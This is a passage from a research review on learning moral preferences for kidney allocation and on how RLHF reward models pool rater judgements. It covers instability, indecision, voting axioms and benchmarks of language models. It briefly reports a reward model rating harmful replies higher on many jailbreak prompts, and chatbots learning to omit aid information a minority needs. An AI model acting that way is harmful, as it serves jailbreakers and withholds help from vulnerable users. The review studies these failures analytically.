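These percentages are less reassuring than they look because the measure can't fall below 50 percent. Someone who answered the same question 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent on average. The averages and the spread between people imply that two answers by the same person to the same contested question would differ about one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

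### Why answers change

Misclicks explain little of this inconsistency. In the five-attribute study, participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. Haste does not explain it either, because on the contested pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average (11 to 14 seconds) than the usual choice (9 to 10 seconds). The number of attributes that differ does not seem to matter either. The patients in the top row of the table differ on all five, yet almost everyone chose the same one every time.

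The difference between the two patients' scores was the best predictor of how stable a person's answers were. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and scored each patient with a weighted sum. On the contested pairs, people with a larger difference gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the weights were fitted to the repeated answers too. When a person keeps switching on one pair, the fitted scores for that pair move closer together.

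A later study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by fitting each person's weights only to questions asked once. Answers were still less stable when the scores were close.

Close cases also reveal the most about a person's weights. Almost everyone prefers a patient who is better on every attribute, so that answer doesn't show how the person trades years of life against dependents. In a logistic model, the information in one answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first patient. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.0475 when $p$ is 0.95, so the answer to an even choice carries about five times as much information if the patients' attributes differ by similar amounts.

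The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts some instability near a tie and uses it to estimate distances. Switching is a problem when people do it for reasons outside the model, such as a change of mind or a different reading of the question. The model's assumptions are then least likely to hold for the answers that tell the analyst the most.

### Refitting the model to each session

Boerstler and colleagues also used the questions they did not repeat. They fitted a separate model to each session of each participant and checked how often two of these models would choose the same patient, across every possible pair of patients. For comparison, they fitted models to different people and to an artificial respondent who followed a fixed rule without error. In the four-attribute study, this respondent chose the patient with more dependents and broke ties by lighter drinking, then fewer crimes,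 then more years of life.

| Models compared (random forests) | Agreement, four attributes | Agreement, five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Separate sessions of one person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Separate sessions of the artificial respondent | 88.3% | 88.6% |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Logistic models agreed slightly more often in every row, but the order was the same.

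The artificial respondent always followed the same rule, so its models' disagreement on more than a tenth of the pairs comes entirely from fitting. A logistic model could reproduce that rule exactly in the four-attribute study, where each attribute had three levels, using weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per level. The logistic models still agreed on only about 90 percent of pairs because 60 answers were too few to recover those weights. More than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions could therefore arise even if that person were perfectly consistent.

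Boerstler and colleagues interpret the remaining gap, between about 80 and 88 percent, as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The gap doesn't show this, because a person who keeps the same rule but sometimes makes mistakes will also produce models that differ more than the artificial respondent's do. An artificial respondent that made random errors as often as real participants did would have been a better comparison.

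The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 points more often than with other people. But the comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which had five to ten times as many answers as the single-session models used to measure self-agreement. The models fitted to more answers had less fitting error, which makes agreement between people look high by comparison.

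### Change of mind or noise

In their larger study, Keswani and colleagues looked for patterns in the changes among 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each patient in the questions had eight attributes. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. Models of sessions further apart in time agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), so little of the disagreement looks like steady drift.

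The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the agreement between their session models. The 147 people who were stable on both relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many attributes and shifted the weights between them. Personal models had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. In three of four tests, the unstable group's models also became less accurate as time passed after training.

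A decision rule should follow a change in someone's answers if they have decided after reflection that a patient's drinking is irrelevant, but not if they have started ignoring drinking because the fortieth question is tedious. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show whether the people who came to use fewer attributes were tired or had worked out what they really thought.

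Measuring how stable a person's answers are doesn't help much in predicting their choices. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) added this measure as an input to models of pooled answers from the repeated kidney survey. Accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points across three types of model and two datasets. This makes sense, since knowing that someone often switches doesn't tell you which patient they will choose next.

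### Letting people flip a coin

People may also switch answers because the survey made them choose when they had no preference. In the first of two experiments, McElfresh and colleagues gave two groups the same 15 kidney questions. One group of 60 had to choose a patient. The other 62 people could also choose to flip a coin, and did so for 30 percent of their answers.

| Treatment of the answers | Support for the more popular patient |
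|---|---|
| Choice forced | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips discarded | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips split evenly | 77% |

Neither way of handling the coin flips reproduces the forced answers. If the two groups held similar views, about 71 percent of the people who wanted a coin flip would have chosen the more popular patient when forced to choose, a smaller share than among the people who were willing to choose.

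In McElfresh and colleagues' invented vote, allowing indecision changed the winner. In their experiment, the same patient led on each of the 15 questions in both the group forced to choose and the group allowed to be undecided, but the level of support differed. On one question, the forced group favoured a patient by 54 to 6, while in the other group 22 people chose that patient, 5 chose the other, and 35 wanted to flip a coin. A ranking fitted to the forced answers would always save the more popular patient, and 90 percent support would seem to justify this, even though most people who could choose a coin flip did so.

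McElfresh and colleagues report a similar pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks and the other four. Most people who must choose a patient save the lighter drinker, but most who are allowed to flip a coin do so. Forcing a choice turns a difference that hardly matters to people into a consistent disadvantage for the heavier drinker.

### Five models of indecision

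The second experiment asked why people decline to choose. Two groups of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients, who varied in age, drinking and number of dependents, and only one group could flip a coin. McElfresh and colleagues gave each response a score: $S_1$ for choosing patient $i$, $S_2$ for choosing patient $j$, and $S_0$ for the coin. The probability of response $r$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

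The models differ in how they calculate the scores from the patients' utilities, $u_i$ and $u_j$, and a personal threshold, $\lambda$. The researchers fitted every model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. The last two columns show how many people each model predicted best, leaving out 26 people who could have flipped a coin but never did.

| When the person is undecided | $S_1$ | $S_0$ | Best, coin allowed | Best, choice forced |
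|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are nearly equal | $u_i - u_j$ | $\lambda$ | 29 | 26 |
| The patients are far apart | $u_i - u_j$ | $2\lvert u_i - u_j\rvert - \lambda$ | 11 | 31 |
| Neither patient is a good choice | $u_i$ | $\lambda$ | 8 | 1 |
| Both patients are good choices | $u_i$ | $2\min(u_i, u_j) - \lambda$ | 22 | 1 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every attribute | $i$'s smallest advantage on any attribute | $\lambda$ | 0 | 2 |
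| Standard logistic model | | | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | | | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | | | 30 | 61 |

The most common of the five explanations was that people saw the two patients as nearly equal, but it was the best fit for only 29 of 106 people. Another 22 seemed to choose the coin flip when both patients had a strong claim. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people are undecided for different reasons.

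The models predicted answers only slightly better than the standard logistic model. For the typical participant who had the option to flip a coin, the near-equality model gave the actual response an average probability of about 43 percent, compared with 41 percent for the standard model and 33 percent for guessing. With 20 test answers per person, these differences are too small to show reliably which explanation applies to which participant.

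The forced-choice results are even weaker evidence about indecision. McElfresh and colleagues were surprised that so many people fitted a model in which they hesitate when the patients' utilities are far apart. The likely reason is a difference in scale between the models. In a forced choice, the prediction depends on $S_1 - S_2$, which is twice the difference in utility in the top two models and equal to it in the next two. The researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1, so the top two models could represent a decisive person better, whatever their rule for indecision. Those two models have opposite rules for when people hesitate, but their median fit to the forced answers was the same.

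A respondent who chooses to flip a coin may be indifferent, may want to avoid responsibility, or may have concluded that chance is the fair way to decide between two people in need. In the last case the respondent isn't undecided, and a rule based on that answer would allocate the kidney by lottery.

### Indifference and conflict

A person may be undecided because nothing important separates two patients, or because important things pull in opposite directions. Flanigan and Si distinguish these cases with two sums. Let $d_k$ be patient $i$'s advantage over patient $j$ on attribute $k$, and $w_k$ the attribute's weight:

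$$\text{stakes} = \sum_k w_k \lvert d_k \rvert, \qquad \text{balance} = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

A person is indifferent if the stakes are below some threshold, and conflicted if the stakes are high but the balance is small relative to them. Suppose two attributes have weights of 0.5 each. If one patient is 0.1 better on one attribute and the patients are equal on the other, the balance and the stakes are both 0.05. If that patient is instead 0.8 better on one and 0.7 worse on the other, the balance is still 0.05 but the stakes are 0.75. A Bradley-Terry model predicts the same answers in both cases, although only the second is a dilemma.

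Flanigan and Si simulated forced choices by people in either state. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important attribute, and some favoured the patient most like themselves. The errors in the fitted weights were 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions were mostly good, with an average loss of 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the value at stake. But in the worst case for each rule, the loss was 17 to 39 percent of the largest amount that could be at stake. A rule with distorted weights can therefore perform well in tests on typical cases and still make a very bad decision about an unusual patient.

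Allowing an "undecided" answer avoided the distortion and made learning faster. In one setting, decisions based on 25 questions lost an average of 0.03 percent with the extra answer and 1.2 percent without it, even though the forced answers followed the model's assumptions perfectly. An "undecided" answer shows that the two patients' scores are close, which narrows down the weights much more than knowing only which score is higher. Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted made learning barely any faster.

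These results come from simulated people who reported their own state accurately and answered questions that a program had picked to be as informative as possible. Flanigan and Si note that real people might overuse the "undecided" option to save effort.

### How people explain their choices

Keswani and colleagues recruited 20 members of the US general public for their interview study between January and July 2024. Participants imagined that they were community members on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which attributes should count, then explained their choice of patient in each of three pairs. The researchers tailored one pair to each participant's priorities and based the other two on contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues.

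The interviews partly support additive scores. Participants rated five descriptions of how they might have decided, and many thought the closest was weighing the attributes and adding them up. Some had counted points for each patient while thinking aloud. But they could say only which attributes mattered more, without giving exact weights, and much of their reasoning didn't fit a simple sum.

| Pattern in the interviews | What a model needs to express it |
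|---|---|
| It matters whether a patient has dependents, but not how many | A sum, after recoding the number as yes or no |
| Waiting time matters only once it reaches about five years | A sum, after recoding the years with a threshold |
| Dependents matter only if the patient is young | A term that combines two attributes of the same patient |
| Waiting time counts for more when the patients are otherwise similar | A rule that looks at both patients together |
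| Years of life come first, and dependents matter only if the years are close | A rule that looks at both patients together |
| The person changes their mind or wants more information | Something other than the recorded choice |

Recoding and combined terms are standard fixes, but the analyst must know which ones each person needs. The two patterns that depend on both patients are harder to fix, because no method that gives each patient a fixed score can express them. For the participant who put years of life first, suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 16 and has one, and C would gain 12 and has two. A and B are close, so B wins on dependents. B and C are also close, so C wins. But A and C are eight years apart, so A wins. These preferences form a cycle, so any ranking must contradict at least one of the three answers,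 no matter how many questions the survey includes.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about an attribute while explaining it. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then treated them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgements. Some wanted to know more about the patients first, and a person who guesses at the missing details differently on different days can give different answers even if their values stay the same. One participant chose the patient with a dependent over the one who would live longer and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would record this as an ordinary vote for that patient. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging or arguing back and forth, and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews.

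Some participants distrusted their own weights. For example, they thought being parents biased them towards patients with children, and they hoped a computer would be more objective. Seventeen of the 20 urged caution about using AI for these decisions and recommended substantial human oversight.

People don't always explain accurately how they decided, and three pairs per person are too few to check their explanations. The interviews are better evidence of which kinds of rule a model should allow for than of how common each kind is.

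### Models that learn rules of thumb

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model around some of these patterns. It first replaces each attribute $x_k$ with an edited value, $h_k(x_k)$, and then adds up the edited values:

$$P(x > z) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \big[h_k(x_k) - h_k(z_k)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. The model learns the shape of each $h_k$ from the person's choices, so it can fit a threshold or diminishing returns without an analyst choosing them in advance. One attribute can also change how the model edits the others. The researchers tested the model on 15 and 40 participants from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, and on five simulated people who followed rules of thumb from the interviews.

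| Model, fitted to each person | Four attributes | Five attributes | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Logistic classifier | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Learned editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The logistic classifier is the fairest comparison. A Bradley-Terry model with attribute weights is a form of logistic regression, so its low score with five attributes probably reflects how the researchers set it up. For real people, learning the editing rules improved accuracy by at most one percentage point over the classifier, much less than the variation between participants. The gain was larger for simulated people designed to use such rules.

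In the five-attribute study, a model that always predicted a person's usual answer would have been right about 93 percent of the time on the repeated pairs, which left little room for improvement.

The better argument for the new model is that people can check it. For one participant, it showed that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, that past crimes hardly counted, and that years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents. Its accuracy was 78 percent, against 76 percent for the logistic classifier. The classifier also gave dependents a large weight and crimes a small one, but it didn't capture the other patterns. If the participant objected to ignoring years of life for patients with dependents, someone could correct the rule before a hospital used it. But the model still scores each patient separately, so it can't represent the cycle in the earlier example.

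### Pooling, repetition and consistency

Boerstler and colleagues accept that pooling many people's answers, as a public rule does, can smooth over individual instability, though it doesn't help a tool meant to follow one person's values. Even in a pooled result, instability can shrink the margin between two options without changing their order. If 60 percent of people usually favour patient A, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14 percent of the time, the survey will show about 57 percent for A.

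The same reasoning applies to the original kidney survey, which asked each question once. The single ranking contradicted 30 percent of answers on pairs where each patient had some advantage. If people had given something other than their usual answer a tenth of the time, only about 25 percent of them would usually have disagreed with the ranking.

Pooling answers is less reliable when one side wavers more than the other. If 55 percent of people lean towards A but choose it only 70 percent of the time, while the other 45 percent choose B 99 percent of the time, A gets 39 percent of the answers. Perhaps a firm minority should prevail over a hesitant majority, but the pooled answers would make it look as if a clear majority of people favoured B.

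Another problem for rules that preserve differences between people is that a mood lasting a whole session shifts all of a person's answers in the same direction. With only one session per person, a hierarchical model or a lottery over views would treat that shift as a lasting difference between people.

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions for any policy as serious as kidney allocation. If someone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 95 percent of the time, and the majority of five 98 percent. If they give it 60 percent of the time, the majority of five will match it only 68 percent of the time. Such a person may be undecided, and recording that would be more accurate than repeating the question until one patient is favoured. Repetition is also hard to organise. In the study of moral change, only 132 of the 1,227 people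 who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

It may also be right for a decision rule to be more consistent than the people it learns from. Keswani and colleagues argue in the interview study that a model should capture people's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them. Two patients with the same claim should not get different treatment because a respondent was tired. This argument is strong when there is a considered rule to recover. But when a person's considered answer is to flip a coin, a consistent rule would flip a coin every time, while a fitted ranking would always choose the same patient.

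## Language models trained or instructed with moral preferences

Training has already given language models priorities between patients, and anyone can ask them the kidney questions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced these. They reused questions from three of the kidney surveys to compare the models' answers directly with people's.

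### The same 28 pairs

In one test, each model judged each of the 28 pairs of the eight profiles from the original kidney survey 30 times. The last four columns show how often each profile won.

| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other illness | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | rare | none | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 30 | rare | cancer | 77% | 83% | 74% | 81% |
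| 2 | 30 | frequent | none | 63% | 60% | 57% | 72% |
| 5 | 70 | rare | none | 56% | 58% | 72% | 47% |
| 4 | 30 | frequent | cancer | 44% | 42% | 29% | 53% |
| 7 | 70 | rare | cancer | 36% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| 6 | 70 | frequent | none | 24% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| 8 | 70 | frequent | cancer | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

All nine models agreed with people on the top two profiles and the bottom two, but some ordered the middle profiles differently. Five models, including GPT-4o, ranked the 70-year-old who rarely drinks (profile 5) above the 30-year-old who drinks heavily (profile 2), while people did the reverse. Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro reproduced people's order exactly. The two DeepSeek models' win rates imply that they saved the younger patient about 97 percent of the time when the patients' ages differed, compared with 84 percent for people.

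Dickerson and colleagues conclude that these two Gemini models match people's priorities and that the DeepSeek models are too rigid about age. But the human order in this comparison comes from counting wins, the method that put profile 5 above profile 4 although a narrow majority chose profile 4. Only DeepSeek's order agrees with the majority in all 28 pairs, so whether Gemini or DeepSeek looks closer to people depends on the voting rule researchers apply to people's answers.

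On several of the contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' survey, most models chose the patient that most respondents had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

A model's priorities also depend on whether it can see its earlier answers, as it could in the main test. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation instead, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. In a separate set of 14 questions, the same change led Claude to choose a different patient in 36 percent of cases but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice. All of Claude's switches were between patients with different numbers of dependents.

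### Disagreement and coin flips

On those 14 questions, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, while repeated runs of a model differed from the model's usual choice only 0.2 to 6 percent of the time. But repeated runs are more like one person answering again than like different people answering, and individuals also rarely change their answers on clear pairs. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would put every case to the same model, so one model's habits would replace the whole spread of human views.

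People who could flip a coin did so for 30 percent of their answers, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models, though still much less often than people. The models also rarely chose options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" when these replaced the coin.

### What 3,960 human answers changed

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models, using a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The data came from 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' second experiment. The researchers trained the models on thirty answers from each person and tested them on the other ten. A second version used the answers of people who could also flip a coin.

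| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin allowed, before | Coin allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Small neural network, fitted only to the answers | | 77% | | 67% |
| Decision tree, fitted only to the answers | | 78% | | 64% |

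Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points. It also brought particular choices closer to people's. For example, the models saved the lighter drinker much less often than people did before training, and about as often afterwards. But the best language model only matched a decision tree at most four questions deep, which a person could read in a minute.

None of the models flipped a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 percent of their coin flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient. They also failed to flip a coin on more than three-quarters of the questions where the person was undecided and had flipped one.

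A language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together can't reflect each person's own priorities. Dickerson and colleagues tried to capture those priorities without fine-tuning, by showing a model 20 of one person's answers in the prompt and asking it to predict the other 20. With the examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 57 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58 to 64 percent. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers reached 82 percent, so the examples contained information that the language models didn't use.

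### A reward model as a pooled score

Developers rarely fine-tune a chatbot on kidney choices. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with pairwise judgements of the chatbot's own replies. A rater sees a prompt $x$ and two replies, and picks the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score $r$. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe, training minimises

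$$\sum \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-)\right)}\Big)$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's actual choice, so this is the same maximum-likelihood fit as in the kidney survey. The reward model, however, scores replies that no rater saw, without using a list of attributes. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two replies. The model therefore has to use similar pairs to estimate how often people prefer one reply to another.

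The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original chatbot, and a higher $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and 64 percent of raters prefer one of them, which makes its score 0.58 higher. After training, the chatbot gives the preferred reply 64 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 95 percent of the time with $\beta = 5$. The developer's choice of $\beta$ therefore determines how uniform the chatbot's answers become when raters disagree.

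### Raters the model can't tell apart

Reward models usually receive no information about who made each judgement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", including the rater's identity, mood and instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count.

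The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score, with a small penalty on large scores. Under these conditions, fitting a reward model amounts to counting wins, as it did for the kidney profiles. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Zermelo. They note that Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable, which critics say rewards bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

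Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most users come from rich families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poor students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20 percent gain 10. The average benefit is 1.2 units, but replies with the information lose 80 percent of comparisons with replies that omit it, so a chatbot trained on these comparisons learns to leave it out.

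Borda count and average benefit can differ because someone who desperately needs an option can do no more to raise its Borda count than rank it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two measures give the same order if people's departures from the average vary independently and in the same way for every option. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average benefit, even with unlimited data. As with any Borda count, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their views.

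To see the effect in a real dataset, the researchers used comparisons collected by Anthropic, which had asked some raters to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A reward model fitted to the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher on 52 percent of "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. A model fitted to the harmlessness data did so on 4 percent, and one fitted to both on 25 percent.

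Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each reply, which should be wide where hidden context divides the raters. In one version, each reply has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a > b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Another version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, reduced the jailbreak figure to 13 percent when the researchers judged each reply by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution. When they used average scores instead, the figure was 32 percent, worse than the ordinary reward model's. The improvement came from judging replies by their worst case. That caution suits a harmful request, but it would also penalise the Pell Grant reply, because a reply that most people mildly dislike has a poor worst case too.

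### When the fit overrules everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the resulting ranking puts the preferred option higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between all pairs of options form a single order, the resulting ranking matches that order.

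Counting wins breaks the majority standard, as in the A, B, C example and for profiles 4 and 5 in the kidney survey. A reward model that can give each option any score still satisfies Pareto optimality, but Ge and colleagues show that a reward model can violate it when each score must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Their result covers the Bradley-Terry fit and many similar fits. It assumes that all raters rank all the options and that a weighted sum of the same features describes each rater's ranking exactly.

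In an example based on their proof, replies differ only in bluntness and detail. Two-thirds of raters like both equally, while the other third care only about avoiding bluntness. Reply a has 2 units of bluntness and 1 of detail, b has 1 of each, and c has none. The larger group ranks them a, b, c and the smaller group c, b, a. Every pair splits 67 to 33, so the best fit spaces the three scores evenly, which requires a weight of about 0.47 for bluntness and zero for detail.

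Another reply, d, has 0.01 less bluntness than c and 0.02 more detail. Both groups prefer d to c, but the fitted weights give d the lower score because the weight on detail is zero. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of this kind for every reply, so that the additions hardly change the fit. In this example, the error is less than 0.01 and would barely affect training.

The proposed rule fills the ranking from the top. It tries options in order of how many majority contests they win, and accepts one only if some weighted sum can put it in the next position without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule meets both standards, but like the original theorem, it assumes that weighted sums can describe the raters' preferences.

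Two replies from late 2026 examine how far the problem extends. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that more flexible reward models can also overrule a unanimous preference. They construct sets of options where this happens for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with limits on their weights. A large network may still respect unanimity on ordinary data, since a model flexible enough for its dataset approaches the unrestricted case. They also find that weighted sums respect unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space and the two options always differ by the same amount, though the sums can still violate the majority standard. Developers choose which model outputs to compare, so they could move their data closer to these conditions.

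Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead add a correction to each option's weighted sum and look for the smallest total correction that meets both standards. A new reply has no such correction, so they also add a penalty for each preference that the weights violate. On one real dataset with labels for each rater, their weights violated 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the Bradley-Terry fit.

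In practice, the majority standard may rarely apply. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), majority cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, at least for preferences without special structure. Unanimity also becomes rarer with more raters, so Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, each of which favours one of the two replies.

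### Changing the voting rule

Developers can change the implicit voting rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' individual answers with the majority's choice before fitting. An unrestricted fit then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, so in the A, B, C example, A would come first instead of B.

Language models produce many near-duplicate replies, which can also change the result. Suppose 60 raters prefer reply A and 40 prefer reply B, and a slightly worse paraphrase of B is then added. If the paraphrase takes the place of C in the A, B, C example, B ends up above A.

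Nash learning from human feedback looks for a chatbot whose replies win at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival chatbot, without fitting a score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares how much average benefit each method can guarantee. Suppose again that people facing the largest possible difference choose the better option 95 percent of the time. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee more than about 60 percent of the highest possible average benefit. Nash learning reaches this limit, while a Borda winner guarantees only about 30 percent. When training must keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, Nash learning keeps roughly the same guarantee, but the guarantee for RLHF can become far worse.

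Nash learning still doesn't represent a minority. If 60 percent of raters prefer one of two replies, an unrestricted version gives that reply every time, and it would drop the Pell Grant information too. It mixes replies only when the majorities form a cycle or tie. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a single fixed reply can't reflect a lack of consensus, and proposes making a model's behaviour proportional to the share of people who hold each view. A chatbot would then work more like the lotteries for kidney exchange, and it would be just as hard to explain to one user why another got a different answer.

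### Priorities written into the prompt

A developer can also state the priorities in words. To test this, researchers need to know which values a model prioritizes without instructions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, infer this from dilemmas between conflicting values. They use ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and power. In one scenario, an upstream country plans a dam that would give it regional dominance but devastate ecosystems downstream.

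The researchers put 1,440 such questions to each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 6 for how strongly it expressed a given value, and the researchers ranked the values by average score. Tradition and benevolence ranked higher in the dilemmas than in an ordinary questionnaire about abstract values for all ten models, while conformity ranked lower for nine. A model's stated priorities are therefore a poor predictor of its choices.

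For GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, they then added an instruction to act as a person governed by one supreme principle, naming each of the ten values in turn. The named value ranked first in all 20 tests. In two of them it had already ranked first without the instruction, but power rose to first from ninth place in GPT-5.2 and from tenth in Qwen3-Max.

This is strong evidence that a prompt can change which value a model expresses most, but weaker evidence about whether models follow a ranking, because the test didn't check the order of the other nine values. The instruction also asked the model to play a role, and GPT-4o graded how much the reply expressed the value, so a reply could score high on power by discussing it at length. Other parts of the prompt can also change priorities. When the researchers demanded an immediate, binding choice in an emergency, security rose in all ten models.

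Researchers have also tried using measured rankings to predict behaviour. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranked each model's values from a dataset of 43,960 questions that set two values against each other. The rankings sometimes predicted what the models did on other questions, but not consistently.

### A trained score or a written ranking

The kidney score was easy to check because three multipliers reproduced its ranking, but a reward model has no such list of multipliers. Even if its last step is a weighted sum, the weights apply to features the network learned itself, and further training then spreads their influence through the chatbot. Developers can still test the chatbot from outside, as Dickerson and colleagues did with the 28 pairs, but such a test covers only the questions and format used.

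Anyone can read a written ranking, object to it and change it, but the ranking leaves out how much more each factor matters than the next. "Age matters most, then drinking, then other illness" correctly summarizes the weights fitted to people's answers, and it also describes DeepSeek's choices. Applied as a strict order, this ranking favors a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer over a healthy 70-year-old, whereas the weights fitted to people's answers favor the 70-year-old. A model given only the ranking has to decide this case itself, and its users may not find out how it decides until the case comes up.

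Whoever writes the instruction could add numbers or worked examples, though the models learned little about each person from the 20 examples in Dickerson and colleagues' prompts. For a choice with three attributes, a developer could also make the decision without a language model. The four-level decision tree predicted people's choices as well as the best fine-tuned model, and a hospital could publish the tree.
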